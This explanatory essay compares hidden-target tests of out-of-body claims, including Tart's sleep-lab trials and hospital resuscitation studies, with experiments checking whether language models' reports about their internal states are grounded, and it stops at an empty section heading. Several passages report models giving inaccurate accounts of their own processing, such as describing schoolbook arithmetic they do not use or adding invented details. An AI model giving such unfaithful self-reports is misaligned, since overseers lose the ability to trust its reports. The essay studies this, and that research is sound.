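# Hidden-target tests of out-of-body claims, and how far they can check what AI systems report about their internal states

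## What has to be checked, and why a sincere report is not enough

An out-of-body experience is an experience of being located, and often of seeing, from a place outside one's physical body. Random-sample surveys suggest that roughly 6% to 14% of people have had one, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Out-of-Body Experience (OBE)*. Some of these people say they saw things their senses could not have reached, and for decades researchers have tested such claims by hiding a target and asking people to identify it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also generate statements about their own internal states, which an onlooker cannot see. Since 2025 researchers have tested those statements in much the same way, by planting or recording a known state inside a model and then asking the model about it.

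*Six Studies of Out-of-Body Experiences* (Tart, 1998) describes a young woman who slept in a laboratory in the mid-1960s and reported that she had floated up towards the ceiling and read a number on a high shelf. "I needed to go higher because the number was lying down," she explained. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern representing the word "dust" to the internal numbers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Its reply described a sense of dust "that feels artificially prominent in my processing", though on most such trials the model gave no correct answer.

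The fact that would confirm the woman's report was outside her, on a shelf, while the fact that would confirm the model's report was inside the model. This difference affects what a success would mean, but in both cases, being fluent, specific and apparently candid doesn't make the report true.

### Sincerity, vividness and detail

The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who began studying out-of-body experiences after having one herself, believes, as a rule, what people tell her about their experiences. If someone reports having flown over St Paul's Cathedral, she accepts that the person experienced this. But in *Are Out-of-Body Experiences Evidence for Survival?*, Blackmore (1983) insists that the experience alone cannot show whether anything flew over the cathedral.

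In *An Out-of-body Experience*, Blackmore (2001) published an account of her own experience, which she had typed as a student in November 1970, three days after it happened. She looked down on the roofs of Oxford, but they were not the roofs she would have seen from there. When she looked back at her body, it had no head. She recalls in *Explaining out-of-body experiences* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2016) that she still came away convinced that spirits can leave the body. It took years of fruitless experiments to change her mind.

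Detail is no better a guide to accuracy than vividness. A Canadian architect claimed to have visited London out of his body and described the houses he had seen in Fulham. He said an English colleague had described the same streets, buildings and entrance yards to him. Blackmore checked and found no houses in Fulham that even remotely fitted the description. The architect was also the source of the claim that his colleague had corroborated it. The Psi Encyclopedia notes that most claims of accurate out-of-body vision rest on questionnaires and case reports, so this weakness is widespread.

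The details a model adds to its report need the same caution. When Lindsey planted the pattern for "constellations", the model's reply mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly in my processing". Lindsey treats such a reply as verified only in that the model detected something and named the right concept, and the model may have invented the rest.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave reasons to doubt even sincere reports about one's own mind. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice using a general theory of what would plausibly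 cause it, and that they are right when the theory happens to fit. Sincere inventions of this kind are usually called confabulation.

Researchers still disagree about how much the stocking experiment proves. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that the sceptical reading picks the wrong target for introspection. Newer evidence also shows that people sometimes know how they chose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then state how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The stated weights correlated with the actual weights, worked out from the choices, at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes,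 and at 0.57 for films. But people's confidence alone would not have shown which reports were accurate.

### How a language model comes to talk about itself

A language model works on text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and runs the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer is a round of calculation that revises every token's list, partly with information from the tokens before it. A mid-sized model such as Qwen3-14B has 40 layers. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

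A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens them to neural activity in a brain, and they are about as hard to interpret. But a researcher who runs the model can easily record all of them, and can also change them while the model is working.

Training determines what the layers compute. Its main phase adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people describing what they notice, feel and think. A model trained on it can therefore give a fitting answer to a question about its inner life, whether or not any part of its computation examines the state in question. Lindsey calls such writing a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent.

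A model's description of how it does simple addition can differ from how it actually does it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path roughly estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when a user asks how it reached 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing it. This looks much like the stockings case, where a plausible general account was also given in place of the actual cause.

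A report can be wrong even when it is made directly from the activations. Anthropic trained a copy of Claude to turn activations into English, and its explanations sometimes contain details that were never in the text the activations came from, such as a white jacket.

### Occurrence, match and cause

Any report of this sort raises three questions, and an answer to one does not supply the others.

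- Did the experience or state occur?
- Does the report match the facts it is about? A report that does is veridical.
- Did those facts cause the report? A grounded report is one that the state it describes has caused, so that changing the state would change the report.

Because of how an out-of-body experience is defined, an honest description of one is almost enough to establish that it occurred, though not that anything left the body. The description can still be wrong, because people can misjudge their own experience or put it into misleading words, and nobody else can look. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) traces this difficulty to two kinds of privacy. Nobody can introspect into another person's mind, and introspection offers the only direct access to conscious states. The situation is nearly the reverse for an AI model. Researchers can confirm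 that a pattern was present in the activations, because they put it there or recorded it, but Lindsey does not address whether any experience goes with the pattern.

Matching has to be checked separately, even when a model performs the task well. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose products on behalf of fictitious characters with hidden preferences, then asked it how much weight each character gave to features such as price and noise. Partway through training, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions followed its own choices only weakly (about 0.25). Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

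A report that matches the facts may not have been caused by them. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is correct, because it has the layered design outlined above. But as Lindsey points out, it may say this because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. If so, the report is veridical but ungrounded, and the model would presumably still call itself a transformer if its builders had used a different design with the same training text. Nisbett and Wilson describe the human equivalent, in which people give the true reason for a choice because it is the reason anyone would guess.

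To establish grounding, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's internal states while keeping the visible text the same, so a change in the report could not come from a change in the text. For the number on the shelf, the question is whether the woman would have named a different number if that number had been there instead. This test rules out a lucky guess, but not a glimpse of the paper in a reflection.

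### Ordinary routes and privileged access

Showing that the hidden fact caused the report is not enough, because a glimpse of the target could also cause an accurate report. One also has to know how the information arrived. Leakage is any ordinary route by which information about the hidden fact reaches whoever makes or scores the report. The definition includes the scorer because someone who knows the answer can easily read it into a vague description.

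Many of the ordinary ways a model could learn about its internal state depend on text, because every token it produces becomes part of its input. If a researcher pushes its activations towards some subject, the model may write a few sentences on that subject and then infer its internal state from them. Anyone else who read those sentences could draw the same inference. Researchers want to find privileged access, meaning access to a state that does not depend on evidence an outside observer could also use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you feel yourself but other people have to infer from your face or what you tell them.

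The same work describes a case in which a model seems to have such access but does not. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and a model will estimate its own temperature when asked. It generally reports a high temperature after a prompt to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a prompt for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. A different model that sees only the prompt and the sentence estimates the temperature just as accurately.

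Morris and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on people. They showed observers all the choices another participant had made and paid them to estimate that person's weights accurately. The choosers were still more accurate about their own weights than the observers were, which suggests they were doing more than inferring them from their own behaviour.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence from models as mixed. One model, trained for the purpose, predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had learned from records of that behaviour. But when other researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) go further and judge the current evidence insufficient.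 They argue that even privileged access would not be enough, because a model must represent its own states as states, not merely use them. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review also relies on its internal states, and no one calls that introspection. This standard is demanding, and a report could be grounded and useful to someone checking on a model without meeting it.

### The logic of a hidden-target test

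A hidden-target test tries to get at match and cause together. It has four steps.

1. Fix a target. The target is the fact against which the experimenter checks the report. The experimenter knows it or a machine has recorded it, and the one reporting does not get to see it. A random draw is best, because then nobody can choose a target that suits the likely answer.
2. Close the other routes to the target, so far as anyone can think of them.
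3. Record the report before the one reporting, or the person scoring, learns what the target was. Otherwise memory and goodwill will improve the match.
4. Compare the number of matches with what chance would produce.

Suppose the target is a single digit from 0 to 9, and the experimenter draws a new one at random for each of 20 trials. Someone who knows nothing about the targets will average two hits, even if they always answer "seven", because each digit has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn. If guessing succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of exactly *i* hits in *n* trials is C(*n*, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* trials out of *n*. Adding up the terms from six hits to twenty gives about 0.011, so six or more hits would happen by luck in roughly one in 90 such experiments. Such a score would be a reason to recheck step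 two before concluding anything else, because the calculation shows only how rarely luck would produce it and doesn't test for leakage.

Step two is also where the target's position matters most. For the sleeper, the target is an object in the room, so the experimenter has to block sight, touch and hearing, and exclude anyone who might give away the answer. No known channel then remains. A model's target is in the same calculation that produces its words, so a channel from target to report exists from the start. The experimenter has to block the indirect route through visible text, at least until the model has answered.

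## How the brain locates the self, and how experimenters can shift it

Self-location is the sense of where one is in space. People normally feel that they are inside their bodies, and they rarely notice that their brains have to compute this. Vision provides the layout of the surroundings and a view of one's own limbs. The vestibular organs in the inner ear register tilt and movement, and signals from muscles and joints give the position of the limbs (proprioception). Touch contributes less because, as Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke point out in *Multisensory Perception and Bodily Self-Consciousness*, it gives little information about where the body is in a room, except through contact with a surface.

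When these signals disagree, vision often overrides the others. Metzinger (2005), in *Out-of-Body Experiences as the Origin of the Concept of a "Soul"*, gives the example of sitting in a stationary train when the one on the next track pulls out. For two or three seconds you feel your own body accelerate, until you realise the other train is moving. This happens because the view through the window fits both interpretations and you expect your own train to leave.

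The rubber-hand illusion produces a similar mistake about a limb. A participant watches an experimenter stroke a rubber hand while the experimenter also strokes the participant's own hand, which is out of sight, in the same rhythm. Within seconds the rubber hand starts to feel like the participant's own, and the participant misjudges the position of the real hand, usually by a few centimetres. Stroking the two hands out of time doesn't have this effect.

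A person can misjudge where a hand is while still locating the rest of the body correctly. For the whole body, *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood* (Blanke and Metzinger, 2009) distinguishes between where one feels located, the point one sees from, and the body one takes to be one's own. All three shift together in a typical out-of-body experience, but experimenters and surgeons have managed to separate them.

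### Electrical stimulation

In *Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions* (2002), Blanke, Ortigue and colleagues described a woman they were examining before possible epilepsy surgery. When they passed a current through her right angular gyrus, she repeatedly felt that she had left her body. "I see myself lying in bed, from above," the 43-year-old told the doctors, according to Swissinfo. The angular gyrus lies at the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear where two lobes of the brain meet.

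*Inducing out-of-body experiences* (Blanke and Thut, 2006) reports that the effect of electrically stimulating a woman's brain depended on the strength of the current. At 2.0 to 2.5 milliamps, she had only vestibular sensations. At 3.5 milliamps, applied for two seconds, she felt herself just under the ceiling, her back almost touching it, and looked down at her body for about two seconds. She had never had such an experience before, and it came back each time the experimenters repeated the stimulation.

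The effect also depended on what she was looking at. Under a slightly stronger current, her outstretched arms or legs seemed to shorten when she stared at them. With her eyes closed, she felt her upper body moving towards her legs. This is easier to explain if the current disturbed how her brain combined signals about her body than if it replayed a stored scene.

Blanke and colleagues proposed that out-of-body experiences involve two sensory conflicts at once. Signals from sight, touch and proprioception conflict, so a person can see their body in one place and feel it in another. Vestibular signals also don't match the visual scene, which would account for the sense of floating and the raised viewpoint.

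Studies of brain damage implicate the same region. Blanke and Thut mapped the damage or epileptic focus in 13 patients who had reported out-of-body experiences, and the areas overlapped most at the right temporoparietal junction. Only two cases involved the left side. The map is rough because they marked the whole temporal lobe when an old case report gave the location only as "right temporal". The left side can also produce the experience. *Out-of-Body Experience during Awake Craniotomy* (Nakul and Lopez, 2017) discusses a case in which surgeons stimulated tissue near a tumour at the left junction, and the patient reported three times that she was floating below the ceiling.

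*Visualizing Out-of-Body Experience in the Brain* (De Ridder, Van Laere and colleagues, 2007) reports a better-controlled test in a 63-year-old Belgian man who had electrodes placed over his right temporoparietal junction to suppress his tinnitus. The tinnitus persisted, but one setting consistently made him feel that he was about 50 cm behind his body and off to the left. The researchers scanned his brain 12 times while switching between three settings in a randomised order. Bursts of pulses at 3.7 volts brought on the experience within a second, and it lasted 17 seconds on average. Neither the same bursts at 2.7 volts nor single pulses at 3.7 volts produced it.

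The man never saw his body from outside. He still saw the room from where his eyes were, so his sense of where he was had moved but his viewpoint had not. During the experience, activity rose at two places around the right temporoparietal junction. It also rose in the right precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, but that result appeared only at a looser statistical threshold, with no correction for the number of places examined. De Ridder and colleagues could not say whether the experience requires an already abnormal brain, which people with epilepsy or tinnitus may have.

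Evidence from healthy people is less direct. Blanke and Thut describe an experiment in which volunteers looked at a drawing of a person, imagined themselves in that person's position, and said which hand was marked. The temporoparietal junction was active for longer, and more strongly, when the imagined position resembled the one people report from out-of-body experiences. According to Metzinger, magnetic pulses applied to the region made it harder for people to imagine this shift. But Aspell and colleagues note that such pulses have not produced an out-of-body experience.

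### Cameras and touch

In 2007 two groups found ways to shift self-location in healthy people without touching the brain. Ehrsson (2007), in *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, gave 18 volunteers headsets showing live video from two cameras two metres behind them, so that each person saw their own back. The experimenter touched the volunteer's real chest with a plastic rod the volunteer could not see, and moved a second rod towards a point just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would be. One participant remarked, "I was sitting over there, behind myself."

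The volunteers rated their agreement with a statement that they were some distance behind the image of themselves, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +2.1 when the two rods moved together and +0.5 when they alternated. A second statement, about floating from the real body to the cameras, averaged −2.1 even in the condition that produced the illusion. So people weren't just agreeing to anything strange that the experimenter suggested.

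Ehrsson also wanted evidence that did not depend on a questionnaire. In a second experiment, with 12 new volunteers, he swung a hammer at the point below the cameras and measured the volunteers' skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. The response was larger after simultaneous touches than after alternating ones. Participants also reported more anxiety after simultaneous touches, 4.3 against 2.6 on a ten-point scale, although Ehrsson had told them that the hammer would never hit them.

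Ehrsson ran a third experiment, with 11 people, to test whether simultaneous touches had merely taught people to expect a blow whenever they saw something approach. It compared the illusion with touches that participants could see landing on their real shoulder. Sight and touch matched in both conditions, but the response to the hammer was again larger after the illusion. However, the person swinging the hammer knew which condition had just ended, so the result depends on that person having swung it the same way every time.

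Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007), in *Video ergo sum*, used similar equipment to shift people's sense of where they were forwards. They stroked each participant's back while the participant watched the same strokes on a video image of that back, which appeared in front of them. Participants felt that the virtual body was theirs. The experimenters then moved the blindfolded participants and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing. The participants stopped too far forward, towards where the image had appeared.

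In walking tests of this kind, people usually misplace themselves by about 10 to 30 cm towards an image of their body that seems to be about two metres away. A fake body also produced the effect, but a rectangular object produced little or none. Scientific American's *The Lab Route to Out-of-Body Experiences* explains that the controls ruled out a general tendency to walk too far.

The direction of the shift seems to depend on where people see the touch. In *Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness* (2009), Lenggenhager, Mouthon and Blanke compared the two set-ups in people who were lying down and saw their own body as if it were below them. Participants imagined dropping a ball, and pressed one button when it left their hand and another when it reached the floor. A longer imagined fall suggests that a person feels higher up. The falls were shorter after participants were stroked on the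 back and saw the touch on the body below than after they were stroked on the chest and saw the touch near the camera.

Aspell and colleagues also worried about questionnaires, because participants fill them in after the illusion ends and the experimenter's expectations can influence the answers. They attached small vibrating devices and lights to people's backs and had them say quickly whether each vibration was high or low on the back, ignoring the lights. A light at a different height from the vibration slows the answer, especially when the two seem close together. This interference grew during synchronous stroking. It's hard to see how a participant would fake that to please an experimenter.

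In these experiments, researchers tested whether reports were grounded without hiding a target. When they changed the timing or place of a touch, participants' reports, walking and skin responses changed too. "I was sitting behind myself" is false about where the person sat, but it can still be a grounded report of where they felt they were. Although a language model has no body, researchers apply the same logic when they plant a pattern in its activations and check whether its reports change.

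The stroking was not hidden, so an attentive participant could tell simultaneous touches from alternating ones and guess what result the experimenter hoped for. De Ridder's shuffled settings gave the patient fewer clues.

### Metzinger's self-model account

In an experience as convincing as the one in 2002, people can feel that they are just below the ceiling when nothing is there. Metzinger explains this with a self-model, a single conscious representation that the brain builds of the whole person, including the body's position and the person's own mental states. He calls the model "transparent" because people cannot recognise it as a model and take its content to be themselves.

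Metzinger argues that the classic out-of-body experience contains two such models. One represents the physical body as seen from outside. The other, often floating above it, is where the person seems to be looking and thinking from, and only this one feels like "me". Someone in this state can reason clearly and still have no way to notice that the position is invented. The account predicts a vivid experience whether or not anything has left the body.

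On this account, an experience can also mix accurate and invented details. Metzinger cites a patient who saw his body from outside in the clothes he was actually wearing, but always with combed hair, even when he knew it was uncombed. Other patients accurately described their own convulsions during seizures. The Swiss biochemist Waelti, unable to move in bed one night, felt himself roll out onto the floor and realised that his physical head would have hit the bedside table.

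Some of this material probably comes from memory. Blackmore proposes that a brain cut off from its usual sensory input builds a substitute scene from stored information, a theory Metzinger adopts as compatible with his own. Many people remember places as if from above, which would help to explain the view from the ceiling, and perhaps Blackmore's own experience of flying over Oxford, in which she saw the wrong roofs.

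If out-of-body experiences come from a fault in combining bodily signals, people prone to them might also combine those signals less well at other times. Arnold, in *Out-of-Body Experiences Linked with Poor Sense of Own Body*, describes a survey of psychologically healthy people, one in four of whom had had such an experience. Those who had were worse than the others at copying a mannequin's posture and working out which of its hands wore a piece of jewellery. This fits the hypothesis, but a correlation can't show whether the experiences or the poorer performance came first.

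### How far the laboratory versions go

The camera illusions are weaker than the experiences they imitate. Blanke and Metzinger, like Aspell and colleagues, judge that neither 2007 set-up induced an out-of-body experience. They compare the result to heautoscopy, in which a person sees a double of themselves and may be unsure which body they are in.

Virtual reality has not reliably produced the feeling of being out of one's body. In *EEG Signature of Out-of-Body Experiences Induced by Virtual Reality* (2023), Martial, Cassol and colleagues gave seven volunteers a virtual body that moved with their own, then raised their viewpoint to the ceiling of a virtual room. In one condition the body below kept copying their movements, and in the other it lay still. The median rating for floating was 5 out of 7 when the body moved and 7 when it lay still, but the medians for "I felt out of my body" were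 only 3 and 2. An earlier study with nearly the same set-up had found a median of 6 for that statement in both conditions.

Martial and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Compared with rest, slow delta waves took up a larger share of the signal while the body below lay still, and alpha waves took up a smaller share in both conditions. But they recorded the resting signal before the headset went on, so these differences may reflect wearing the headset and watching a moving scene as much as any change in self-location.

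Out-of-body experiences caused by brain stimulation or seizures come closer in strength to spontaneous ones but differ in mood. Six of the seven patients in *Out-of-body experiences associated with seizures* found the experience unpleasant or frightening, whereas people who have them spontaneously more often describe them as pleasant. The same mechanism could cause both, with epilepsy adding the fear, but nobody has shown that.

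In *From laboratory targets to experiential authenticity*, Weiler, Pehlivanova and Cozzolino (2026) regard reports of verified details that the person supposedly could not have seen or heard as a main challenge to brain-based explanations. None of the experiments above addresses such reports. Ehrsson's volunteers saw their own backs accurately, but a camera supplied the view.

This objection confuses the question of why someone feels that they are near the ceiling with the question of whether they learned anything there. Producing the feeling with an electrode does not answer the second question. Reports of accurate sight challenge the brain account only if ordinary sources of the information have been ruled out, which requires a hidden target. Metzinger proposed first making the experience repeatable in the laboratory and then testing what people perceive during it. He also recognized that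 a hallucination could contain correct information about the surroundings if the brain had picked something up, such as a half-heard conversation, and could not trace where it came from.

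## Hiding a target from someone who reports leaving the body

In 1957 Charles Tart, then an engineering student, hypnotised several classmates and suggested that their minds travel to the basement of a house some miles away. The two parapsychologists who lived there had arranged an unusual collection of objects in one corner. Tart avoided finding out what they were so that he couldn't give anything away. The students' descriptions occasionally resembled the objects, but Tart found the resemblances too vague to rely on. He couldn't tell how often someone who just imagined a cluttered basement would have done as well.

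He was right to stay ignorant of the target, but he chose one that nobody could score. A designer also has to decide where the target sits, when the report becomes final and how likely a lucky guess should be. These choices affect each other. For example, a five-digit number is easy to score and very hard to guess, but anyone who glimpses it for a second has the whole answer.

### Miss Z and the number on the shelf

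Miss Z was Tart's name for the young woman who reported reading a number on a high shelf. She babysat for his family, and since early childhood she had occasionally felt that she was floating near the ceiling at night. Tart suggested that she test this at home by writing the numbers one to ten on slips of paper, turning one up at random without looking, and trying to read it if she found herself out of her body. A few weeks later she told him that she had done this seven times and had been right every time. The chance of guessing correctly seven times in a row is one in ten million, but nobody had observed these trials.

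She was about to move away, so Tart studied her in his sleep laboratory for only four nights. Each night, once she was in bed with the electrodes attached, he went to his office, opened a table of random numbers and threw a coin onto the page. He copied the five digits above the coin onto a small piece of paper, in figures about two inches high. Then he carried the paper into her room in an opaque folder and slipped it onto a shelf. To read it, a person's eyes had to be at least six and a half feet above the floor, so she could not read it from bed. He had told her to memorise the number if she floated high enough to see it, then wake up and tell him.

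On the first three nights she gave no number. On the fourth, just before six in the morning, her brain waves shifted for seven minutes between what looked like light sleep and brief waking. Then she said over the intercom that the number was 25132, and she was right.

A guess at a five-digit number has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. Even if she had guessed on all four nights, her chance of getting one right would have been only about 1 in 25,000. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation, and the dispute has been about whether she could have learned the number by ordinary means.

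She might have seen the digits reflected in the plastic casing of a clock on the wall above the shelf. Tart went back to check this with Arthur Hastings, a parapsychologist and skilled amateur magician. They let their eyes adapt to the dark and saw nothing in the casing unless they shone a bright flashlight directly on the digits. Tart concluded that she would have needed hidden equipment to read them this way, and he had no reason to suspect she had any.

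She could also have stood up on the bed. Tart thought the electrodes left her too little room to move, but he was not in the room with her, and the psychologist James Alcock has asked why nobody monitored her with a camera. Blackmore has pointed out that climbing up would have disturbed the brain-wave recording, and that the recording was disturbed at that point. By Miss Z's account, she had been awake for about five minutes. None of this shows that she got up and looked, but it can't be ruled out from the record.

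Tart was struck that she correctly described the paper as lying flat, when she had apparently expected him to prop it against the wall. This adds little to the evidence, because she could have worked it out from his telling her that she would need to float high to read the paper, and anyone who stood up to look would have seen it.

People who believe in psychic powers objected that Tart knew the number, so Miss Z might have read his mind without leaving her body. He agreed that the study was too crude to exclude this. He might also have given her a hint by ordinary means. In his original report, Tart wrote that her success was not conclusive evidence of a psychic effect. He later said that he had meant this as routine caution and had always thought extrasensory perception was the best explanation. Repeating the test with a camera and a number Tart did not know would have been far more informative,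 but Miss Z moved away and he could never trace her.

### Robert Monroe

Tart's other well-known subject was Robert Monroe, an American businessman who later wrote popular books about his out-of-body experiences. Monroe spent eight late-night sessions in a hospital laboratory in Virginia between December 1965 and August 1966, and never saw the target number. But on the last night, he told the technician that he had left his body and seen her with a man. She replied that her husband had come to keep her company. The laboratory's policy was to keep visitors out of subjects' sight.

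Weiler and colleagues present this as a verified observation outside the planned target. They do not mention a remark in the technician's notes, which Tart quotes, that Monroe may have heard the visitor cough during a cigarette break between his two periods of sleep. Monroe's account includes the man's height and curly hair, but he wrote it the next morning, after he had met the husband. Before the meeting, he had said only that a man was there. He had also described an earlier excursion that night in which he came upon two men and a woman he didn't know, and nobody counts that as a miss.

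Some months later, after moving to California, Tart tried to guide Monroe to his new home from across the country. He told Monroe which night but not what hour, and picked a random time to start concentrating on him. Five minutes after Tart and his wife began, Monroe called to say he had felt a hand pull him out of his body. His description of the house and what the couple were doing was wrong, and included too many people. Tart admitted that the description alone would have led him to conclude that nothing psychic had happened, but he kept wondering about the timing. Monroe had gone to bed about 20 minutes before Tart started, so an experience around that time is not very surprising.

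Monroe had one more session in 1968, when Tart asked him to read a five-digit number in the room where the experimenters sat. He reported finding himself outside the building, facing a courtyard that he might have seen from Tart's office that afternoon. In Tart's final study, in 1970, about seven highly hypnotizable people all had vivid experiences of leaving their bodies, and some felt that they had entered the locked room containing the targets. Their descriptions did not clearly resemble the targets on the table.

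### Targets visible from one place only

A correct number would show that the person had somehow learned it, but not that they had gone to the shelf to read it. In the 1970s the parapsychologist Karlis Osis built devices meant to distinguish these possibilities. Each displayed a randomly determined image with several parts, including an optical illusion visible only from directly in front of a viewing window. Alex Tanous, who said he could leave his body at will, lay in a distant soundproof room and tried to place himself at the window. If he had some general power to know about hidden things, he might get the ordinary parts right, but he should see the illusion only if he was viewing it from the window.

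Tanous's overall scores on both devices were no better than chance. Weiler and colleagues report that in the second half of each study, his results were significant, or nearly so, on the trials he had said he felt confident about. The probability of getting such scores by chance was about 0.05 on one device and below 0.008 on the other.

These figures need a correction for the number of groups one could test. Two devices, two levels of confidence and two halves make eight groups of trials. If the groups were independent and only luck were at work, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 in about 34% of such experiments, and at least one would have a p-value below 0.008 in about 6%. Scoring different parts of the image separately adds more chances of a low p-value. The result would be stronger if Osis had committed to that one group beforehand.

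In a follow-up with Donna McCormick, published in 1980, Osis placed sensitive strain gauges in a shielded chamber in front of the viewing window, to detect any disturbance if Tanous was present there. Tanous's accuracy over 197 trials was modest, but the gauges moved more when he identified the target than when he missed. Weiler and colleagues think this opened a new avenue for research. But comparing hits with misses makes sense only if the hits were more than lucky guesses, which his scores on the images had to show first.

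Keith Harary also reported leaving his body at will. *Studies of Communication During Out-of-Body Experiences* (1978), by the parapsychologist Robert Morris and his colleagues, describes a test that used Harary's kitten as a detector. Harary tried to visit the kitten in another building during some periods and not others, so the hidden fact was the timing of his attempts. The kitten was calmer during these attempts in the early sessions, but the effect did not hold up in later work, and human observers could not reliably tell when he was supposed to be there.

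Both men were unusual subjects, but John Palmer and his colleagues tested undergraduates between 1974 and 1978, using randomly chosen pictures from photography magazines as targets. They tried to induce out-of-body experiences with relaxation, sensory deprivation, or lights and sounds. Weiler and colleagues find no consistent evidence of extrasensory perception across these studies. Students did slightly better than chance after simple sensory deprivation, but additional stimulation reversed the trend. This reversal could reflect a real difference between the procedures, but small random fluctuations could also produce it.

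### Images above hospital beds

Some people who survive a cardiac arrest describe watching their own resuscitation from above. Researchers can test these reports in hospitals by placing a target where it is visible only from above, since the patient is unlikely to have seen it in any ordinary way. The research is slow because nobody knows in advance which patients will have an arrest, where it will happen, or who will live to describe it.

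Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues (2014), in *AWARE—AWAreness during REsuscitation*, enrolled patients at 15 hospitals in the United States, Britain and Austria from 2008 to 2012. Staff put up about 1,000 shelves in places where they expected to resuscitate people. Each shelf held a picture visible only from above, such as an animal, a religious symbol or a newspaper headline. They also fixed a picture of a triangle to the underside of each shelf. A patient who described the triangle would probably have seen it in the ordinary way, by looking up from the bed.

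The study recorded 2,060 arrests, and 330 patients survived to leave hospital. Researchers interviewed 140 of them, and 101 completed a second, more detailed interview. Nine had memories that met the standard questionnaire's threshold for a near-death experience, which can include feelings of peace, separation from the body or entering another world. Two of the nine recalled seeing and hearing their own resuscitation, but neither had been near a shelf. Only 22% of the arrests happened in wards that had shelves.

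No patient identified a hidden image, but these two patients had both collapsed away from a shelf, so their reports were never really tested. If where patients collapse is unrelated to what they later recall, the chance of this happening was 0.78 × 0.78, or about 61%. The researchers would have needed 13 such patients to have a 95% chance that at least one was near a shelf. At the rate they observed, that would take more than 13,000 cardiac arrests.

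In the second study, AWARE II, research staff went to patients whose hearts had stopped, bringing a tablet that displayed one of ten images and headphones that played the names of three fruits. Targets no longer had to be in the room beforehand, but few patients survived to be interviewed. Of 567 patients at 25 hospitals, 213 regained circulation, according to PsyPost's *The brain can exhibit signs of consciousness long after the heart stops*. Of these, 53 lived to leave hospital, and 28 gave interviews.

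| | AWARE | AWARE II |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 2,060 | 567 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 330 | 53 |
| Interviewed | 140 | 28 |
| Reported some memory from the period | 55 | 11 |
| Near-death experience | 9 | 6 |
| Identified the hidden image | 0 | 0 |

*AWAreness during REsuscitation – II*, by Parnia and Keshavarz Shirazi, reports that one of 28 patients identified the sounds, but Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies* states that none recalled them. Even one correct identification is little evidence of out-of-body sight, because the patients were wearing headphones and could have heard the sounds normally. The image was a fairer target but easy to guess. If all 28 patients had picked one of the ten images at random, about three would have been right, so a single correct choice would not have been impressive.

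A later study avoided the problem of survival by choosing planned operations. Surgeons repairing certain large blood vessels sometimes cool the body to below about 20°C and stop the circulation. For *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025), Ross, Jan and colleagues enrolled 36 such patients and interviewed 35. The tablet worked properly in 29 operations. No patient remembered the image or the words played through the headphones. When the interviewers asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients named "apple, pear, banana", which were the words that had been played. Ross and colleagues consider this a possible sign of unconscious learning. But those are among the first fruits anyone would name, and the study would need to ask people who had not heard the words to find out how often they give the same answer.

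The Vienna group, which took part in AWARE and continued for seven years afterwards, was the most careful about how to handle a possible match. *Lapses of the Heart* (Sterz, Berger and colleagues, 2023) describes a laptop fixed above one emergency bed, facing the ceiling. It showed images drawn at random from a pool of 29 and changed them every few hours. The main interviewer did not know what the images were. The laptop logged what it displayed, and opening the log would leave a trace. The researchers agreed not to read the log until the study was over.

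The researchers interviewed 126 patients, and only one described an out-of-body episode. In 2017, a 79-year-old woman who had lain on that bed said that she had seen a field of pink flowers like water lilies as she was waking up, and that it was great the staff had been able to display it for her. The researchers suspected she was describing one of their pictures, but they kept to their agreement and waited until 2021 to look. None of the images displayed while she was there resembled her flowers.

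If they had checked at once, they might have searched the log for the picture that fitted best, or questioned her again knowing the answer. Sterz and colleagues conclude that the mismatch confirms that consciousness depends solely on the brain. One patient is too few to support that conclusion, and she had not claimed to see anything from the ceiling.

### Twenty-one practitioners in Brazil

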